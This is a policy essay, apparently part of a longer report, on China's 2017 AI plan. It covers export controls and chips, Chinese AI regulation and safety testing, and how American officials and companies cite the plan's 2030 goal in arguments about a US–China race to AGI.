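In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of the most advanced graphics processors to China. Singer and Sheehan judge that the effect was modest at first, because Chinese companies had stockpiled chips and Nvidia designed new ones that complied with the rules. By mid-2025 the US government had tightened the rules on one of these new chips, the H20, and a shortage of good chips may have been why DeepSeek's next reasoning model was delayed.

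Chinese developers partly made up for the shortage with efficiency. CAICT credits DeepSeek with achieving strong performance at low cost by designing its algorithms, software and use of hardware together. Nathan Lambert wrote in Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, that Moonshot was going "toe to toe" with Anthropic and OpenAI with far fewer resources. The controls have not stopped China from following closely.

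Leading costs more than following because the leader also pays for the experiments that fail. CAICT expects the power use of the world's largest AI computing clusters to grow about 4.2-fold a year over the next three years, or roughly 74-fold in total. Its examples of gigawatt-scale clusters, which each use about the output of a large nuclear reactor, are American, with others planned in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and India, and it names no Chinese ones. MIIT reports a large national total of 1,590 exaflops for 2025 (an exaflop is a billion billion calculations a second), but this capacity is spread over many sites and cannot all be used to train one model.

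China's alternative is to make its own chips. In CAICT's tests, some domestic chips ran DeepSeek-R1 about as accurately as Nvidia's H800. This result shows little, because a model should give much the same answers on any chip that works properly. Chips differ more in speed, cost and suitability for training, which accuracy doesn't measure. In December 2026 MIIT was still calling for breakthroughs in "high-end chips and underlying algorithms", two of the gaps that the plan's drafters had named nine years earlier.

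Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warns that the gap could widen to as much as nine months because of the controls, immature Chinese chips and a crackdown on distillation. This is a forecast, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's scores in the same weeks suggest the opposite. The controls probably matter more for the 2030 goal than they have for the gap so far, and their effect will depend heavily on how quickly China can mass-produce good chips.

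### Rules and safety

The plan called for initial ethical norms and regulations in some areas by 2020. An expert committee under the science ministry published principles for responsible AI in 2019, which roughly met the target for norms. Regulation was slower. Singer and Sheehan describe the years up to early 2020 as a time of minimal regulation, with only preliminary responses to recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

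The main rules came after that, most of them from the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. From March 2022, companies that recommend content by algorithm had to disclose more about how they do it, let users control personalisation, and promote "positive energy", a phrase too vague to enforce. Rules on synthetic media followed in January 2023, requiring labels on AI-generated content and real-name registration for deepfake services. The regulator's first draft of rules for generative AI, in April 2023, would have required all training data and outputs to be true and accurate, which no developer could have guaranteed. Scholars and companies objected, and the final version in July was much softer. Since September 2025, further rules have required AI-generated content to carry visible labels and hidden ones in the file's metadata.

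The plan called for China to have an initial system of laws, ethical norms and policies by 2025. By then it had a working body of rules and a registry, to which companies submitted 238 generative AI services in 2024, up from 64 in 2023. But regulators, rather than the legislature, issued all four sets of rules. The government postponed a comprehensive AI law after ChatGPT's release, when helping companies catch up seemed more urgent, and none appears to have passed by December 2026. China therefore met the target for policies, but only weakly for laws.

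The same target included the ability to assess and control AI safety. The regulator's teams test models before release, but Singer and Sheehan report that these audits concentrate on how a model answers politically sensitive questions. Work on more dangerous failures is newer and mostly voluntary. Around the time of R1's release, 16 Chinese companies announced safety commitments similar to those international companies made in Seoul in 2024. A few weeks later, a group of Chinese institutions launched a counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. CAICT also has its own safety benchmark.

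Tests abroad suggest that control, at least, is still weak. The safety nonprofit SaferAI gave Z.ai's GLM-5.2 tasks in offensive hacking and in biology with possible weapons uses, and the model refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the update, for about $1,000 per attack. Chinese regulators could not recall either model because the weights of both are public.

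## How the plan is used in arguments about a US–China AI race

American executives, officials and advisers have cited the plan or its 2030 goal since 2017, usually as evidence that China means to overtake the United States. Many describe the goal in stronger terms than the State Council did. They have also used it to argue for very different policies, from easier immigration for scientists to a crash programme to build AGI.

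### American uses, 2017–2026

Four months after the plan's release, Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company Alphabet, presented the three steps as a forecast in *Eric Schmidt Keynote Address at the Center for a New American Security* (2017). He said that China would catch up with the United States by 2020 and be better by 2025, and that "by 2030 they will dominate the industries of AI". He said the Chinese government had stated this itself, but its actual goals were weaker. For 2025 it wanted only some technologies to lead the world, and for 2030 it aimed to lead overall, which is a weaker goal than dominating.

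When a questioner later asked for Schmidt's own forecast, Schmidt expected the American lead to last about five more years, by which time China might have caught up. Defense One's headline, *China Will Surpass US in AI Around 2025, Says Google's Eric Schmidt* (2017), nonetheless presented the Chinese timetable as Schmidt's prediction. The next month, CNAS's commentary *China’s Artificial Intelligence Strategy Poses a Credible Threat to U.S. Tech Leadership* (2017) wrongly stated that China had announced it would lead the world in AI by 2025, when the actual goal was 2030.

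Schmidt wanted Americans to react to the plan as they had to Sputnik, the first satellite, whose launch by the Soviet Union in 1957 frightened the United States into founding NASA. The policies he proposed were mild: a national strategy, more money for basic research and visas for talented foreigners. Kai-Fu Lee applied the comparison to China, calling AlphaGo's victories the country's "Sputnik Moment" and presenting the plan as part of the response. Over 280 million people in China watched AlphaGo play Lee Sedol in 2016, so the games may well have helped create a sense of urgency. But drafting of the plan had begun before AlphaGo's match against Ke Jie, which Lee treats as the central event.

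Schmidt later chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a US government body. Its 2019 interim report mentioned China more than 50 times, according to Fortune (2019), which linked the commission's concern to China's 2030 goal. In their 2021 *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and Work wrote that they took seriously China's ambition to surpass the United States as AI leader "within a decade". That timeline fits the plan's 2030 goal, though the plan doesn't name a country to surpass. NSCAI's *Final Report* called for $32 billion a year in non-defence AI research by 2026 and a lead of at least two generations in chips.

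The most drastic proposal came from another commission that advises Congress, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission. Its *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024) recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" AGI, with multiyear contracts for AI companies and priority access to supplies. It describes the 2017 plan fairly accurately, as a call for funding and support to make China "a leader" by 2030, and its description does not mention AGI.

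AI companies have used the 2030 goal too. In March 2025 OpenAI told the White House that, as the United States approached AGI, the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". That October, OpenAI (2025) used the same goal to argue for more power plants, noting that China had added 429 gigawatts of capacity in 2024 and the United States 51. However, China's new power plants also supply its factories, homes and electric cars, and would be an advantage in AI even without the plan. OpenAI stood to gain from the policies it recommended.

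In April 2026, three people gave different accounts of China's goals at a hearing of the House committee on China. According to the Coalition for a Prosperous America, an advocacy group, the chairman's main message was that the Communist Party sought full AI domination by 2030 and stole because it could not win fairly. Mahmood (2026), of the America First Policy Institute, agreed that China aimed to overtake the United States by 2030 but thought this ambition exceeded its abilities. Chan (2026), of the Brookings Institution, cited the 2017 plan as evidence that Chinese policymakers mainly want to use AI in factories, hospitals, schools and government offices.

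### The race argument

Few of these people set out the whole argument, but it runs roughly as follows:

1. China officially aims to lead the world in AI by 2030.
2. The Chinese state can bring this about.
3. Leading means reaching the most powerful AI first.
4. The United States must therefore speed up, or at least must not slow down.

Modest policies like the ones Schmidt proposed, funding research and admitting more foreign scientists, would make sense even if China wanted only to catch up. But supporters of a Manhattan Project for AGI have to show that there is a race to AGI and that the United States could lose it.

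### China's aim

The claim that China officially aims to lead is sound, whether the disputed phrase means "the primary" innovation center or "a major" one. Defenders of the race argument can also point to the plan's tone. In DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), the opening paragraph gives building "China's first-mover advantage" as a purpose. The plan also calls AI "a new focus of international competition", says that China must "firmly seize the strategic initiative", and repeatedly ties AI to national security and defence. President Xi Jinping has since used similar language. Johnson quotes him telling the Politburo, the party's top leadership, in 2018 that AI was a strategic lever for gaining the initiative in global technological competition, and urging it in April 2025 to "win the advantage".

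Creemers and colleagues warned in 2017 against seeing the plan merely as a "ploy for world domination", since its drafters were mostly thinking about China's own social problems. They also doubted that one country could lead in AI as a whole. For example, a company might build the world's best language software for Chinese users and still be unable to sell it in other languages.

These objections count much more against the word "domination" than against "overtake". To lead overall, China would have to pass the country in front, which in most of AI was the United States. OpenAI's paraphrase is therefore a fair inference from the goal, but the committee chairman's is not.

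### Whether China can do it

The plan's targets are weak evidence that China can reach them, and the plan worked more as a signal to officials and companies than as a command. The best counter-evidence is a 2024 newspaper claim, cited by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, that China had met or exceeded 86% of the targets in another plan, Made in China 2025. But many of those targets were shares of the Chinese market, such as 70% for domestically made industrial robots. A government can raise those shares by favouring local suppliers, but it has no similar way to gain the world lead in AI research.

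China also has less money for the most expensive part of AI development. Chan testified that Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI in three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone and the four largest American cloud companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026. Chan concludes that the United States would have a decisive advantage if the competition depended entirely on computing power and a race to AGI.

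There is a tension in the argument that China is bent on winning but lacks the capital, talent and chips to do so. If Mahmood is right about these weaknesses, the main danger is that China will copy or steal American work. Better security is an obvious response to theft, whereas building more powerful models faster creates more to steal.

Defenders could drop the claim about the state and base their case on Chinese companies instead. This would strengthen their case, since those companies are only months behind, but it would make the plan largely irrelevant. Triolo and Webster, two of the plan's translators, expected in 2017 that private firms would put China among the world leaders in several AI applications by 2030, and thought a government plan might not be the reason.

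### Whether Beijing is seeking AGI

The race argument also requires that China be trying to build AGI first, because a country could lead the world in factory robots and medical software without doing so.

Johnson makes the fullest case that AGI is state policy, and the best evidence for it comes from local programmes. In 2020 the city of Beijing and the science ministry backed a new institute for general AI, led by the computer-vision researcher Song-Chun Zhu. In 2023 the city published measures for "exploring new paths" to AGI through robots and brain-inspired systems, along with shared computing power and ways to evaluate progress. Anhui province had a three-year plan for general AI. In April 2025 Shanghai issued a programme that divided AGI into subfields such as embodied and scientific intelligence. These programmes use the term 通用人工智能 explicitly, so the case doesn't depend on the single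 ambiguous phrase in the 2017 plan.

The evidence about the central government is weaker. Johnson acknowledges that Xi did not use the term in 2018 but argues that the speech "presupposed AGI ambitions". Johnson also cites a June 2025 meeting at which MIIT officials discussed "general large models". The officials were contrasting these with models built for one industry, so they probably meant existing kinds of general-purpose models. Johnson also describes the AI Plus targets as "AGI-linked", although they measure how widely people and organisations use AI. If every capable model counts as a step towards AGI, nearly any AI policy could be cited as evidence of AGI ambitions.

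Chan takes the opposite view, that the goal of Chinese policymakers "is not to achieve AGI". Chan writes that China is instead running several other races: to make models cheaper, get more people using them and put AI into physical machines. Robotics is a priority of the latest five-year plan and a key target for a new $138 billion state venture fund. Chan's view fits with Singer and Sheehan, who write that Chinese leaders in 2017 mostly understood AI through specific uses such as surveillance and speech recognition.

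A lecture to senior Chinese legislators a year after the plan gives some support to both sides. In *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy*, Tan (2018), a computer scientist and senior official at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, called human-level machine intelligence the "grand ultimate goal" of the field. But Tan also said that general AI had a long way to go, and blamed several past slumps in AI research on unrealistic goals. The lecture probably left legislators thinking that AGI was a respectable scientific aim but gave them little reason to race for it.

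Chan's evidence also has a weakness, because Chan attributes China's focus partly to its shortage of chips and capital, and a government with more of both might choose differently. Johnson is also right that spreading AI and pushing the frontier can go together. Revenue and data from widespread use can help companies build better models, and the 2026 five-year plan encourages research on paths to general AI. Chan accepts that DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about trying to achieve AGI, and Johnson quotes Alibaba's chief executive calling AGI a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal.

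On balance, Beijing now supports research towards AGI and wants its companies near the frontier, but there is little public evidence of a crash programme to get there first. Lack of evidence was also the main complaint about the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's 2024 proposal for a Manhattan Project for AGI. A freelance journalist wrote in the Obsolete Newsletter that the commission was calling for a race on "threadbare evidence". The commission has since broadened its emphasis. In *Two Loops* (2026), its researchers described how cheap open models spread through factories, logistics and robotics and strengthen Chinese industry. This competition is serious, but an AGI project would do little to counter it.

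American legislators evidently want better evidence of China's current intentions. A draft bill that Dang reported on in the South China Morning Post would, for the first time, require the State Department to assess Beijing's AI ambitions in detail, including progress towards AI that can do research autonomously. Congress would learn far more about China's current intentions from that assessment than from a plan published in 2017.

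Defenders can reply that intentions matter less than capabilities. If Chinese companies reach AGI while the state is thinking mainly about factories, the state will still have AGI. This is a good reply and probably the best version of the race argument, but it holds only if the first to reach AGI gains an advantage that others can't quickly erase. Pottinger (2026), a former deputy national security adviser, told Congress that AI would determine who controls "the means to lead in virtually all technologies", and NSCAI argued that advances in AI build on themselves. So far, rivals have matched each new public model within months, which suggests that such advantages are short-lived. That could change if AI did most of the work of improving AI, because a small lead might then grow quickly.

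### Whether the United States should speed up

Even if China wants to develop the most powerful AI first and has a fair chance of doing so, the United States has options other than speeding up. It could also slow China down through export controls and better protection against theft and distillation. If Chinese developers learn a lot from the outputs of American models, faster American releases also help China, so speeding up widens the gap less than it seems to. Chan doubts that distillation fully explains Chinese progress but agrees that American companies should prevent it.

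The claim that the United States must not slow down is also too strong. A country with a three-month lead can spend nearly three months on extra safety work and still be ahead if its rival doesn't speed up. Defenders of the claim can fairly answer that three months is short, that nobody can measure the lead exactly, and that a lost lead may be impossible to win back.

Other critics object to the talk of a race itself. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in a 2018 paper that it could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and make conflict more likely. The safety concern applies even though Americans did not start the talk of a race, since rivalry can make developers careless no matter who began it. The State Council was writing about first-mover advantage four months before Schmidt's speech, and China would still have its ambitions if Americans stopped mentioning them.

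So far the only danger in the argument has been a Chinese victory. The case changes considerably if advanced AI is also dangerous to whoever builds it, for instance because its developers can't control it. Let *C* be the harm to the United States from such a loss of control and *R* the harm from China getting there first with AI that it does control. Suppose that slowing down would lower the probability of the first by *a* and raise the probability of the second by *b*. Then slowing down is worthwhile, roughly, when

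*a* × *C* > *b* × *R*

The usual race argument leaves out the left side of the formula, which covers the risk of losing control of AI. Someone who thinks loss of control would be much worse than a Chinese lead should accept quite a large increase in the chance of a Chinese lead (*b*) in exchange for a modest reduction in the chance of losing control (*a*). All four quantities are guesses, so the formula can't settle the matter, but it shows what the two camps disagree about.

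The best reply is that the United States may avoid almost no harm by slowing down alone. If a Chinese company then rushed to build the same dangerous system, Americans would have lost their lead and would still face the danger. This reply is stronger if China is close behind and its developers are careless. It is weaker if both countries slow down together, because they then avoid more harm and the United States loses little of its lead. Each country would need a way to check that the other was complying, which would take time to build. A shared danger therefore doesn't prove that the United States should slow down alone, but it makes an agreement much more valuable than the race argument implies.

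Some advocates of competition with China also support limited cooperation with it. NSCAI wanted the United States to win against China, but also to seek a Chinese commitment that only humans can authorise the use of nuclear weapons. Its *Blueprint for Action* (2021) proposed talks with China on AI weapons and confidence-building measures, and recommended keeping discussions of escalation separate from the politics of the wider relationship. China's 2017 plan had similarly proposed working with other countries on shared problems, including the "alienation" of robots. People who cite the plan as evidence of a race rarely mention that passage.

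### The same argument in China

The State Council made its own race argument in the opening section of the 2017 plan. It said that the major developed countries had made AI a major strategy for competitiveness and national security, and that China must therefore plan at the national level too. The American argument uses the same reasoning, with China as the competitor. A year later, Tan repeated the State Council's argument to the legislators almost word for word, listing the United States first among the countries that had national AI strategies.

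The first Trump administration cut Huawei off from the Taiwanese company that made its advanced chips, and the Biden administration restricted exports of AI chips in 2022 and 2023. In March 2023 the State Council cited foreign "containment" as a reason to speed up China's technological self-reliance, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission. Chan writes that the American measures "sent shockwaves" through the Chinese system and led to a "Manhattan Project-like program", though for chips rather than AGI. Nvidia held at least 90% of China's AI chip market before 2023, but by 2025 Chinese chips had 41% of it.

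Chinese officials who want to prove that the United States is racing can now quote plainer texts than Americans can find in the 2017 plan. President Trump's executive order of January 2025 made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global dominance" in AI. The strategy that followed in July is titled "Winning the AI Race", according to a House Science Committee hearing paper (2026). In June 2026 the US treasury secretary said America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *US is ‘superhero’, China ‘supervillain’ in global AI contest, American officials warn*, 2026).

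Each country is doing more than reacting to the other, since China was building its chip industry long before the export controls. It founded its two largest chip manufacturers by 2000 and set a goal in 2014 of leading in all major parts of the industry by 2030. The controls made this ambition more urgent and gave its supporters a better argument for funding it.
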